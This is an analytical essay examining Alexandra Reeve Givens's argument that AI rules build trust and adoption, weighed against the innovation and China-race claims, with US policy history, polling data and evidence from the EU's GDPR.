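# Alexandra Reeve Givens on AI regulation, innovation and competition with China

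## Who Givens is and which two claims Givens answers

Alexandra Reeve Givens is the president and chief executive of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US nonprofit that works on civil rights and civil liberties in technology. Since 2023 she has told senators and reporters that rules for artificial intelligence (AI) need not hold the technology back, and that the United States can lead with AI that works and respects people's rights. She answers two claims made by her opponents. The innovation claim is that AI rules slow the development or spread of useful AI. The China-race claim is that US rules would let China take the lead in AI. The White House has backed both claims since January 2025.

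### Givens, CDT and its funders

Givens studied at Yale and Columbia Law School and began her career as a litigator at Cravath, Swaine & Moore in New York. She later handled consumer protection and innovation as a chief counsel on the Senate Judiciary Committee and was the first head of Georgetown University's Institute for Technology Law & Policy, according to *Alexandra Reeve Givens*, a biography from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. *We Must Regulate AI, a Tech-Policy Expert Says*, a February 2026 interview in Washingtonian, adds that she has a background in human-rights law and worked on voting rights in the Senate. Givens told the magazine she realized early on that "the fight for civil rights in the 21st century is a technology fight."

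CDT dates from 1994. It lobbies policymakers and argues in court in the United States and Europe, and it works directly with the companies it wants regulated. Technologists run its AI governance lab, which advises developers on good practice. CDT also helps deployers, the businesses and agencies that use AI systems someone else built, and it comments on draft bills when legislators ask.

Critics have long asked who funds the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT). CDT's *Financials* puts its 2024 US income at about $10.5 million, with 56 percent from foundations and 24 percent from corporations. Google and Meta each gave at least $500,000, as did the Ford and Knight foundations and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Meta's chief executive and his wife. Amazon, Apple and Microsoft each gave at least $100,000, OpenAI at least $50,000 and Anthropic at least $10,000. The largest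 foundations tend to give without naming a project. For example, the Packard Foundation's *Center for Democracy and Technology* lists $750,000 in 2023 and $1.2 million in 2025, both for general support. CDT says donors have "no influence or control" over its priorities or its research.

The published criticism mostly predates Givens's tenure and concerns privacy. When an industry group was drafting "Do Not Track" rules for web browsers, the Washington Examiner's *Rigged?* reported that consumer advocates were worried that Google and Facebook were funding CDT, which held one of the group's three chairs. The Washington Free Beacon's *Consumer Watchdog Took Millions From Google, Quiet on Privacy Concerns* reported that Google gave CDT $2.5 million between 2010 and 2014, more than twice as much as any other company, and noted that CDT was silent in a dispute over Google's data mining.

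It is harder to tell whether CDT's funding influences Givens's position on AI. She asks Congress to impose duties on some of CDT's donors, which the donors' wishes do not easily explain. But those wishes could explain a preference for rules that large firms can handle and small ones cannot. The funding figures cannot settle the question, so the arguments have to be judged on their merits.

### The two claims as their holders make them

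Vice President JD Vance made the innovation claim on February 11, 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a meeting of governments and technology companies. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. R Street's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* quotes him as saying that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off." His two reasons were that restrictions now would unfairly benefit incumbents and that overregulation would deter innovators from taking the risks that progress needs. The first reason is also relevant to CDT's donors, since an established firm with a large legal department has less to fear from a compliance rule than a start-up does.

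Others have explained how regulation could hold back AI. R Street, a free-market think tank, asked in *Winning the AI Future* whether AI would be "born free" or inside "a regulatory cage", and counted more than 1,000 AI-related bills across the country in the first five months of 2025. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* argues that the harm comes from state rules adding up. Each may be bearable alone, but a firm that sells nationally must meet all of them. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, grants that regulating a technology too early can lock in bad rules that later legislators struggle to undo.

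President Trump used the same reasoning in *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an executive order he signed on December 11. He wrote that fifty regulatory regimes make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups." He also objected to the content of particular laws, citing Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which he said might force AI models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

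Bullock, a lawyer who accepts that federal law should override some state AI laws, nonetheless calls the fear of state overregulation speculative for now. He argues that most of the bills will never pass, and that as of late 2025 the state laws in effect placed no significant burden on developers or deployers. Much also depends on what counts as "excessive", a word Vance used with care. Hardly anyone defends excessive regulation, so the disagreement is over whether particular duties, such as testing a hiring tool for discrimination, are excessive.

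The China-race claim adds that regulation helps a foreign rival. Trump wrote in the December order that, "to win," American AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation." The order describes a race with "adversaries" but does not name China. R Street names China and argues that if layers of rules hold back American firms, autocratic governments will fill the gap, and China will gain influence over world technology markets and over what people can say in them. On this view, deregulation protects civil liberties as well as profits, because the alternative supplier is a state that censors. This version of the claim is the hardest for Givens to answer because she cares about the same liberties.

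The innovation claim can be true even if the China-race claim is false. The China-race claim depends on the innovation claim and on three further conditions: the delay caused by regulation must be large enough to matter given the existing American lead, it must affect the kinds of AI in which the two countries compete, and China must not be slowing its own firms to the same degree. A rule that makes a résumé-screening product more expensive to sell in Colorado might well slow that product's spread, but it would not obviously help a Chinese laboratory.

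China could also gain ground if the United States had no AI rules at all. *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) describes a Chinese strategy that combines state-backed companies and control at home with open-source AI abroad. Vance named other factors that would decide the contest. He said building would win the AI future, "from reliable power plants to the manufacturing facilities" that make chips (The Washington Times, 2025), and promised to protect American AI and chip technology from theft (The American Bazaar). None of these factors depends on whether an employer must audit its software.

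A good answer to the innovation claim would therefore also weaken the China-race claim, by removing its first step. The reverse isn't true, because someone could show that China has little to gain from American rules without answering the complaint that those rules deprive Americans of useful products.

### The policy dispute from 2023 to 2026

In 2023, policymakers in Washington expected to regulate AI. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer convened the AI Insight Forums, a series of closed sessions where executives, researchers and advocates briefed senators who planned to write AI legislation. On October 30, President Biden issued an executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Helberger, Morosoli and colleagues (2025), in *Governments Want to Ease AI Regulation for Innovation, But Do Citizens Agree?*, recall that governments were then competing to set standards for responsible AI.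 Congress passed no general AI law. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen later estimated that the initial enthusiasm for regulation lasted about six months.

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and Vance spoke in Paris three weeks after the inauguration. The dispute then moved to the states, which had kept legislating. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing nearly any law aimed at AI. It would have preempted state laws, meaning federal law would override them, without setting federal rules in their place. The moratorium's backers shortened the term to five years, added exceptions and tied it to broadband money. That summer the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip it from the budget bill.

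The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, put innovation first, but Bullock points out that it also called for federal evaluations of the most advanced models for national security risks, better security at the laboratories that build them, and stricter enforcement of export controls. So even an administration committed to both claims saw some government checks as compatible with winning. In November, Republicans in Congress again tried and failed to attach preemption to the annual defense bill.

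The administration used the December order to get around Congress. In it, Trump told the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, told the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones, and threatened the states concerned with the loss of some broadband funding. The order did not itself cancel any state law. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress that would spare state laws on child safety, data centers and the states' own use of AI. Hendrix (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*, reported that the White House adviser David Sacks said at the signing that over 100 state AI bills had already passed. The administration later published a legislative framework, which the International Center for Law & Economics welcomed but found thin on detail.

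In the elections of November 3, 2026, Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). It cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily. Within three weeks, California had unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI laboratories, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

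It is uncertain whether federal rules will follow. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) describes two possible majorities. Progressive Democrats could join populist Republicans to constrain the pace of AI, or moderates of both parties could unite behind faster adoption. Either majority would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono expects the threat of a veto to push Congress toward light rules (*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, 2026). Supporters of the innovation claim lost an election, but the president could still veto strict rules.

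### Where Givens has answered

Givens's main statements span this whole period:

- March 8, 2023: *Testimony of Alexandra Reeve Givens* (2023), for a Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee hearing on AI's risks and opportunities.
- June 13, 2023: testimony to the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Human Rights and the Law, at a hearing on AI and human rights.
- October 24, 2023: *Statement of Alexandra Reeve Givens* (2023), for the Senate AI Insight Forum on innovation, which takes up both claims.
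- February 2025: a remark to the Associated Press during the Paris summit, printed in The Journal, on the limits of trying to out-innovate everyone else.
- February 2026: the Washingtonian interview, in which she rejects a "false distinction" between innovation and regulation.
- November 2026: a panel on the midterm results, which Hendrix (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy*, published on November 6.

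The Paris remark was probably not a reply to Vance's speech. Broadband Breakfast (2025) carried an Associated Press story from the summit, tagged with Givens's name and dated February 10, the day before Vance spoke.

Her audience changed over these years. She addressed the three statements of 2023 to senators who expected to write a law, and the statements read as advice on what to put in it. By 2026 Givens was describing work with companies and with "red and blue states", whatever the federal government chose to do. After the elections she spoke of voters who distrust both institutions and AI companies and "want action."

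### What "trustworthy" means

Givens's case depends on the word "trustworthy", which she defined in October 2023 using two government documents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped develop the Blueprint, testified beside Givens in March 2023. Givens told the senators that the two documents had converged, and her own list merges them.

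| Givens's list, October 2023 | NIST framework | Blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and effective | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient | Safe and effective systems |
| No discrimination or harmful bias | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Algorithmic discrimination protections |
| Privacy and data security | Privacy-enhanced | Data privacy |
| Notice, explanation, accountability, transparency | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable | Notice and explanation |
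| Human alternatives and fallback, where appropriate | No separate item | Human alternatives, consideration and fallback |

The documents overlap, but NIST wrote its framework for engineers and managers, while the Blueprint starts from the people affected by a decision. The NIST framework treats validity and reliability, roughly whether a system does what its makers intended and keeps doing it, as the base for the other qualities. NIST warns that these qualities can conflict. For example, a technique that protects privacy may reduce accuracy when data are scarce. The Blueprint lists what people should be able to expect, including a human to turn to. Both documents treat trustworthiness as a property of the system. Trust is people's willingness to rely on a system, and it may be higher or lower than the system deserves.

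Neither document binds companies on its own. The Blueprint was a statement of principles from an administration that left office in January 2025, and its text is now on the archived Biden White House website. R Street calls the approach behind it "fundamentally fear-based." NIST's framework has always been voluntary. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on NIST to revise it and remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The sharpest conflict with the current administration is over discrimination. Givens considers protection against discrimination part of what makes AI trustworthy, while Trump's leading example of a harmful state law is one that bans discrimination.

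## The argument that rules build trust and trust brings adoption

Givens answers the innovation claim from the point of view of people who buy and use AI. In October 2023 she told senators that businesses, organizations and individuals across the economy were deciding whether to adopt AI tools and needed confidence in how companies design, test and deploy them. She argues that rules can supply some of that confidence and so help AI spread.

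She makes the argument in pieces, mainly in that statement and in the February 2026 interview. Put in order, it has five premises:

1. The benefits of AI depend on adoption. Givens told Washingtonian that "the key to AI success is going to be its adoption."
2. Adoption depends on trust. In the same interview she called adoption "contingent on people trusting these tools and knowing that they can work well."
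3. Buyers and users cannot judge the tools for themselves. In the October 2023 statement, Givens said that a small business owner has "no meaningful rubric or visibility" for telling whether a hiring tool discriminates.
4. Companies' own assurances do not close that gap. The same statement describes them as "hard-to-judge assertions", and in the March 2023 testimony Givens warned that what vendors tell a buyer can be "woefully insufficient."
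5. Legal baselines can close it. Givens told the October forum that legislation would be essential to "creating baseline standards to earn people's trust." She added a condition, that the law must not let companies "simply self-certify compliance with a vague set of standards."

If all five are true, a rule that makes AI more trustworthy will also help it spread, and the innovation claim is wrong about that rule. Givens offers a good deal of evidence that buyers cannot judge AI tools and that vendors' assurances do not help much. She offers much less evidence that adoption depends on trust and that a law can produce trust.

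### What a small business owner cannot see

Givens's main example is a small business owner choosing an automated hiring tool. If the tool scores résumés, the owner sees the scores, but not how the tool reached them or which good candidates it ranked too low for an interview.

Givens explained in March 2023 that developers often build such tools by studying employees whom a company considers successful and looking for the same traits in applicants. If past hiring was skewed, the tool may learn the skew. One résumé screener gave higher scores to candidates who were named Jared and had the word "lacrosse" on their résumés. Amazon found that a tool it was developing marked down résumés that mentioned women's colleges or sports teams, and it dropped the project. Amazon could find the fault because it was building the tool itself, but a shop with a dozen employees that buys a similar product has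 neither the data nor the staff to look for one.

If the tool discriminates, the employer may face a legal claim even though the vendor designed it. The employer has also paid for a product that does not work, and may have to replace it and repair the firm's reputation. The hardest loss to notice is what Givens calls "missed talent", the good candidates the tool screened out who now work for someone else.

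The testimony gives two reasons to doubt what a vendor would tell an employer who asked about its product. A CDT analyst examined the public explanation of its AI by HireVue, which makes hiring software, and found that the qualities its tests claimed to measure had little connection to the duties of particular jobs. Givens also observed that some vendors test for bias against women and people of color with methods that do not work for disability. A vendor could therefore truthfully say that its product had passed a bias test, and the employer could still face a disability claim.

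One of her examples comes from a 2021 article in MIT Technology Review. A researcher answered in German during an automated video interview meant for English speakers, and the software still rated her a 73 percent personality match for the job. A psychologist working with the company said the algorithm had "pulled personality traits from her voice." In 2026 Givens told Washingtonian about testers who completed an interview in a foreign language and scored 80 percent. She may have meant a different test or misremembered the number. The 73 percent figure is safer to use because the testimony includes a source for it.

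In that case, the employer would be paying to rank people by tone of voice. Givens pointed out that intonation varies with age, gender, nationality and disability, so ranking by it could make the tool illegal as well as useless. She added that a bad tool can do more damage than a prejudiced recruiter, because many companies may buy it and reject the same people.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency was in the employer's position when it used the MiDAS system from 2013 to 2015 to look for fraud. According to the testimony, MiDAS wrongly classified between 20,000 and 40,000 people's applications as fraudulent, partly because of errors in linking databases. The state garnished wages and took money from bank accounts, and some people went bankrupt. The agency suffered too, with seven years of litigation before Michigan announced a $20 million settlement.

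However, the claimants suffered more than the deployer. The settlement averages between $500 and $1,000 for each person the system wrongly flagged, which is little for someone driven into bankruptcy. A deployer that considered only its own likely costs would spend too little on testing. That is a good reason for a legal duty, but it is based on fairness to claimants, whether or not the duty helps AI to spread.

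These cases show that an organization can buy an AI system, rely on it and be harmed by a fault it could not easily find. We can't estimate from them how often AI tools fail, because Givens chose them as warnings, and one interview in German and one state's fraud system are not a representative sample of the market.

### Givens's reply to Vance

Givens was in the audience in Paris when Vance warned against excessive regulation. In a statement to Nextgov for *Vance calls for more open AI policy at Paris summit* (2025), she agreed with him that AI can improve people's well-being but said this was "simply not possible without basic safeguards and accountability." She called his picture of regulation a "caricature" that was "out of touch with the needs of businesses and users" who will rely on AI tools.

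Two weeks later, she explained what she meant on the podcast *Lawfare Daily* (Frazier, Givens and colleagues, 2025). On the sidelines of the summit, she had met people trying to build AI tools and sell them to large companies, and they were talking about audits, documentation and transparency. Givens said that financial services companies, healthcare companies and makers of business software would "drive AI adoption." She argued against Vance that these customers want testing, so a politician who mocks concern about safety is not speaking for them.

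The word "caricature" is a little unfair. Givens said on the podcast that Vance criticized three European laws one by one. Nextgov quotes him as wanting "international regulatory regimes" that foster AI instead of strangling it, and he presented these as a way to create trust. So Vance accepted some regulation and cared about trust, although he had in mind cooperation between countries more than a customer's confidence in a product. Adam Thierer of R Street, who praised the speech, told Nextgov that the European model had held back the AI industry's growth and investment there. Givens's reply defended basic safeguards but did not address that complaint. A person could support those safeguards and still agree with Thierer that Europe had gone too far.

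Her account of the summit may also weaken her case for a law. If banks and hospitals already demand audits, perhaps the market can build trust without one. Givens said on the podcast that AI governance comes down to "individual decisions made by individual people every day", and that with the US government absent, the work fell to the people using these tools and affected by them. She thought it should not work that way and wanted government to play a role. A better answer, though Givens did not use the example on the podcast, is that the small business owner, unlike a bank, cannot make a vendor open its records by refusing to buy.

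### Three meanings of "innovation"

People on both sides use "innovation" to mean at least three things: more capable frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose systems), wider adoption of AI, and products that work. A rule can help with one of these and do nothing for another.

Givens's argument most supports products that work. When buyers can't tell a good tool from a bad one, a developer who pays for careful testing can't easily charge more for it, and careless competitors can charge less. Economists call this a market for lemons, after used cars with faults that only the seller knows about. Givens does not use the term, but she describes the same information gap between AI companies and their customers.

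A hypothetical example shows when a rule would also increase adoption. Suppose that a working tool would save the small business $10,000, a faulty one would cost it $20,000, and half the tools on sale are faulty. An owner who cannot tell them apart would lose an average of $5,000 by buying, and so should not buy, even though half the tools would help. If required testing cut the share of faulty tools to one in ten, the average purchase would gain the business $7,000, minus whatever testing added to the price. Buying breaks even when one tool in three is faulty. If the share were already below that, a well-informed owner would buy without the rule, and testing would prevent harm without adding sales.

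So rules increase adoption where buyers stay away because they fear a bad product, but may reduce it where buyers are too confident. Givens told Washingtonian that tools are "being adopted too quickly", without enough thought about their use, and in the German interview and MiDAS cases the problem was too much reliance on a bad system. An effective testing rule in Michigan would have delayed or stopped MiDAS. That would have been a good result, but it would have reduced adoption, at least until the state had a system that worked.

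The argument has little to do with frontier models, so it does not answer someone who worries mainly about the pace at the leading laboratories. Testing a résumé screener does not make the next large model more capable, and it does not obviously hold it back. A supporter of Givens could say that sales to banks and hospitals pay for frontier research, so trust eventually helps there too, but Givens does not make that argument. She told Washingtonian that she prefers to judge AI one use at a time and distrusts talk of a single solution "for all the world's ills." In the October statement she said that innovation was most urgently needed in methods for testing AI systems and reducing the risks they pose.

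### Whether people must trust AI before they use it

More than a billion people use AI, and many of them do not trust it. A February poll by YouGov (2026) found that 63 percent of Americans had used AI and that 58 percent trusted it little or not at all. Because those figures add up to more than 100 percent, at least a fifth of Americans must have used AI despite having little or no trust in it.

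Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), based on a survey from the same month, found that chatbot use had risen substantially since the summer of 2024 and that about a quarter of adults used chatbots daily. More people expected AI to have a bad effect on them and on society than a good one. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that, of the 5,119 adults Pew surveyed, 49 percent used chatbots, 40 percent thought AI would harm society, and 59 percent did not trust the companies to manage it responsibly.

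Use at work has grown quickly too. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) compares polls from April and November 2025, and the November poll covered 1,090 adults. Daily use of AI for work rose from 15 to 23 percent, and the share who never used it for work fell from 58 to 45 percent. Congress passed no general AI law in those seven months. If adoption depended on trust, and trust depended on legal baselines, this growth would be hard to explain.

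For everyday chatbots, the premise is false as Givens states it. A person can try a chatbot for free, ignore a bad answer and stop at any time, which takes very little trust. Givens herself told Washingtonian that people keep using web browsers that invade their privacy although better ones exist. She was rightly arguing that consumer choice cannot be the only protection, but her example also shows people using a product without being satisfied that it protects them.

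Her best reply, as reconstructed here, would be to separate trying AI from relying on it. In the YouGov poll, 63 percent of Americans had used AI, but only 23 percent used it regularly. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (Rutgers) summarizes an online survey of adults that Rutgers researchers conducted in July 2026. They weighted the sample to match the population but did not draw it at random. People may be happy to let a chatbot draft an email but unwilling to let it decide a loan application. Much of AI's value could lie in the more serious uses, and Givens's list of industries on the podcast suggests that she has these in mind.

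The reply helps, but it has two weaknesses. People might try AI and not come back for reasons other than distrust, such as having no use for it, and the polls do not rule these out. Serious uses have also spread without new rules. In her March 2023 testimony, Givens cited a survey by an association of human resources managers in which nearly one in four organizations already used automation or AI for tasks such as hiring.

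The argument is also weaker for people who don't choose the tools used on them. An employer chooses a hiring tool, and the applicant has to accept that choice, often without knowing about it. Michigan did not need unemployed workers' trust to start using MiDAS. Such people's distrust does little to slow adoption, so the case for protecting them has to rest on their rights, and Givens makes that case as well.

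### Whether rules would make people trust AI

Two surveys found that most Americans want more regulation of AI. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey of 2,980 people from a nationally representative panel, in which 76 percent said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Eighty-six percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans held that view. In a Quinnipiac poll described in TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development*, 74 percent supported more regulation and 76 percent said businesses were not open enough about AI.

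But the pollsters asked whether people wanted rules, and Givens's argument depends on whether rules would lead people to use AI more, or for more important things. The October survey hints that many people would not. Among daily users of AI, 73 percent wanted more regulation, compared with 76 percent of people who never used it. If the lack of rules were the main thing keeping people away, non-users should be much more likely than daily users to want them. This is weak evidence, because people avoid AI for many reasons, but it does not support her argument. A proper test would follow businesses covered by a new rule and similar businesses that were not, and compare how much AI they bought.

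Public distrust of government is another problem for this argument. In the Pew survey, 67 percent did not trust the government to regulate AI, a larger share than distrusted the companies. A law could make hiring tools fairer and more accurate without raising trust in them, if most people still believed that nothing had changed. People can want regulation while distrusting the regulator, since they may think the government has done too little and expect that to continue.

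Governments used to make much the same argument as Givens. Helberger and colleagues quote the Canadian government as saying the country needed a framework "to enable citizen trust" in AI and encourage responsible innovation. The European Commission defended its AI Act in similar terms, but Helberger and colleagues read its 2025 action plan as treating regulation as an obstacle. They attribute the change partly to pressure from Washington and a handful of large technology companies, so the change doesn't show that the Commission tested the idea and found it wrong. Their survey in six countries found that citizens did not favor deregulation.

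Givens's 2023 statements contain a better answer. She ended both the March and October statements by saying that businesses and agencies should "know when they can trust" AI tools. In the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the transcript of the March hearing, she said that guidance should also help buyers decide "when to say no to these tools altogether." On this view, a good rule gives buyers reason to trust the tools that deserve it and reject the others. Business buyers are the most likely to respond, because a company choosing software might read a test report that the general public will never see. This claim is more modest and more believable than the one in Givens's February 2026 interview.

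By November 2026 Givens was talking about distrust as a political force. On a panel Hendrix hosted after the midterm elections, she said people felt "deeply disempowered" by an economy and a government that were not working for them. She said they distrusted institutions and AI companies but also wanted governments to do something concrete. She complained that lawmakers "sit idly by" while they hear of massive transformation.

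Polls support her claim that voters want action. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters wanted the government to write new AI regulations. It is less clear that they want those rules so that they can use AI with confidence. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll in which 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and only 8 percent said too slowly. About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said the same of promoting innovation. Brian Chen of the research group Data & Society, who spoke on the panel with Givens, called the public "very anti-AI" and doubted that it was clear which policies would satisfy them. Some voters who want action may hope that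 new rules will slow AI's spread, whereas Givens says rules will increase adoption.

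## The rules Givens proposes and what they might cost

The claim that regulation helps innovation is too broad to test. It covers both a law that made vendors of hiring software publish their test results and a law that halted the construction of data centers, and evidence about one would be a poor guide to the other. So it matters which rules Givens wants. In the October 2023 statement, Givens asked Congress for five things, which differ a good deal in who would pay and how much.

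### Five steps for Congress

| Step | Who would do what | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Audits and impact assessments | Companies that design or deploy AI tools would study how they work, account for the risks and document what they did about them | Buyers, regulators and the public cannot see a tool's faults |
| Baseline civil-rights and privacy protections | Congress would prohibit discrimination by AI systems; companies would protect personal data, and test and explain their systems | People cannot tell when a system has treated them unfairly, or how to contest it |
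| Laws for particular high-risk uses | Congressional committees would review existing laws and fill the gaps; agencies would guide and supervise their industries | Dangers differ by use, from biological weapons to fraud with faked audio and video |
| Standards for government use | Federal agencies would meet public standards for the AI they build or buy | Agencies may use AI without enough openness or accountability |
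| Research and technical standards | Congress would fund work on testing, and federal standards bodies would develop the methods | Researchers still lack good ways to measure bias or explain a system's results |

An impact assessment is a documented study of how an AI system works, whom it could harm and what its developer or deployer has done to reduce the harm. Givens wants companies to assess a system when they build it and to keep assessing it wherever it is used. A résumé screener that works well on a bank's applicants may still fail on a hospital's. She argues that assessments should be compulsory because they should be part of normal business anyway, and because a law would "ensure a level playing field" between companies that do them and companies that don't.

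She left most of the details to Congress. She warned against letting companies certify themselves against vague standards, which implies that someone else must be able to check an assessment, but she did not name an auditor, regulator or penalty. Those choices would largely determine how well the rule worked and what it cost. In 2026 she told Washingtonian that CDT advises lawmakers on their bills so that they don't "stop all use of technology whatsoever by accident" or leave loopholes "so big you can drive a truck through it." So she accepts that some AI laws would block useful technology, a more careful position than her 2023 assurance that requiring trustworthy AI "will not curb innovation."

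Both mistakes can begin with how a rule defines AI. Companies profile consumers with methods ranging from regression analysis, a standard statistical technique, to neural networks. In IAPP's *How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state level powers*, Steve Elkins, a Democratic state representative in Minnesota, argued that no judge or jury could determine where in that range AI begins. He was criticizing the proposed federal ban on state AI laws, but anyone who drafts an AI rule has the same problem. The definition may be so wide that it covers a spreadsheet, or so narrow that a vendor can escape it by describing its product differently.

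The Center for Democracy & Technology's *AI Action Plan*, its comments to the Trump administration in March 2025, adds detail to parts of the list. It asks federal agencies to identify high-risk uses, test systems before and after deployment, and give people notice and a way to appeal. Prosecutors would have to tell defendants when AI had produced evidence or leads against them. According to the comments, agencies reported 2,133 uses of AI in 2024, a 200 percent increase in a year.

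For private companies, CDT relied mainly on voluntary NIST standards and existing law. It wanted the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, to pursue sellers whose AI was not fit for purpose. It also opposed immediate restrictions on open models, which anyone can download and build on. This approach is less strict than the audit mandate Givens sought in 2023, perhaps because CDT was advising an administration, which cannot pass a statute.

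### Where the costs would fall

In September 2025, Adam Thierer of R Street argued to a House Judiciary subcommittee against rules like the first one on Givens's list. In *Adam Thierer Testimony*, Thierer (2025) urged Congress to stop states from requiring AI audits or algorithmic impact assessments to prevent discrimination. If government had to impose such duties in advance, he wanted Congress to do it. Otherwise, states could rely on their general laws, which punish harm after it happens.

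Thierer thinks compliance costs hurt small technology firms most, and quotes the remark that "paperwork favors the powerful." Simple arithmetic supports this. A hypothetical $100,000 audit would take 10 percent of the revenue of a firm that earns $1 million a year, but 0.01 percent of the revenue of one that earns $1 billion. Thierer doesn't estimate what an audit actually costs, but he counts almost 50 bills pending in California and over 130 in New York.

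Givens's list is vulnerable here because she wants assessments from companies that deploy AI as well as from those that design it. The small business owner choosing a hiring tool is a deployer, so a rule meant to help the owner could also cost the owner money. Givens proposed research spending to help "companies of all sizes" meet the standards, but no exemption for small ones. Congress could make the vendor pay for one thorough study and share it with every customer, who would need only a short check of their own use. That would reduce the cost to the small business, but a start-up vendor would still have to pay for the full study.

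Thierer's alternative, relying on lawsuits, also burdens small firms. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, note that courts typically find liability for discrimination only after it has occurred, and mostly against the employer or landlord, because a software supplier is harder to sue. A small business that buys a faulty tool is therefore more likely to be held liable than the company that sold it.

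Thierer also objects to the timing of regulation. He calls Europe's approach "regulate-first" and says it treats entrepreneurs as guilty until they prove themselves innocent. This is a difficulty for Givens, who says that innovation is most urgently needed in methods for testing AI. If the methods are immature, a law that prescribes a particular test may lock in a bad one, but leaving tests out of the law invites the vague standards she warns against. Congress could require companies to assess their systems and disclose the results, and let NIST choose the tests and revise them. Companies would have to pay again when the tests changed, but the law would not go out of date so quickly.

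In November 2026, the Center for Data Innovation warned against an alliance of progressives and populists. It thought the alliance's agenda could include moratoriums on data centers, pauses in AI development and heavy taxes on AI companies, and would risk constraining American firms. Givens's 2023 proposals were narrower and included none of those measures. The center also favors "sensible safeguards" and more federal money for AI safety research, which is close to her fifth step. Its better complaint is that a debate about rules leaves out what government could do to spread AI in health care, education and manufacturing. Givens says that adoption is the key to success, but her list consists mostly of duties and offers little direct help to businesses that want to adopt AI.

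### Evidence from Europe

Researchers have studied how one large technology law, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), affected the app market. The law has limited how companies collect and use personal data since May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of the market, they estimated that consumers' benefit from apps would be about a third lower in the long run. Because nobody can reliably predict which apps will succeed, halving the number of new apps means losing some good ones, even though many of the lost apps were surely bad.

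Jia, Jin and Wagman, in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), compared venture funding in the European Union and the United States before and after the law took effect. Relative to American deals, the number of European deals fell by about 18 percent and the money raised in an average deal by about 40 percent. The American comparison helps rule out a worldwide dip in investment as the cause. But the study covers only the first months, when some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave.

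These results count most against Givens's second step, a comprehensive privacy law that includes data minimization, meaning companies collect only the data they need. GDPR is such a law. A similar law would probably lead to fewer new products, so its supporters would need to argue that the privacy is worth it. Neither study estimates the value of the privacy people gained.

The results apply less well to impact assessments. GDPR applied to almost anyone who handled personal data, including a hobbyist with a free app and no way to pass on the cost, whereas a hiring-software vendor can raise its price. A duty limited to decisions about jobs, loans and benefits would affect far fewer products than GDPR did, but one covering every company that builds or uses any AI tool might affect more. Givens's wording in 2023 did not clearly rule out the broader duty.

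Thierer goes further, claiming that European regulation "devastated" the continent's digital economy. The law professor Anu Bradford disputes this in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), arguing that the gap between American and European technology comes from deeper differences in their legal and economic systems. She blames Europe's fragmented digital market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and weaker record of attracting foreign talent. Google, Amazon and Facebook were dominant well before GDPR took effect, which supports her argument.

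But Bradford is explaining why Europe has no company like Google, and a law that played no part in that can still put thousands of small developers out of business. Her article is good evidence that regulation doesn't account for all of Europe's lag. It doesn't show that a new rule would cause no economic harm, and the two GDPR studies are good evidence that some rules do.

### State laws and a national standard

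Bradford's point about fragmented markets also helps Givens's opponents. If different national rules hold back a European start-up, different state rules could hold back an American one.

Thierer makes that argument for preemption. He says AI systems become more valuable as more people use them, so barriers between states waste some of that value. He also expects confusion if dozens of states define "high risk" or "consequential decision" in their own ways, and he objects that firms follow the strictest large state, which lets California or New York set policy for everyone. He quotes three Democratic governors who share the concern, among them Jared Polis of Colorado, who signed his state's AI law and then called on Congress to override such laws. OpenAI's Ben Rossen told an IAPP retreat that companies had found differing state privacy laws "manageable" because the laws share concepts, but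 that a patchwork of rules for frontier models would be "really damaging."

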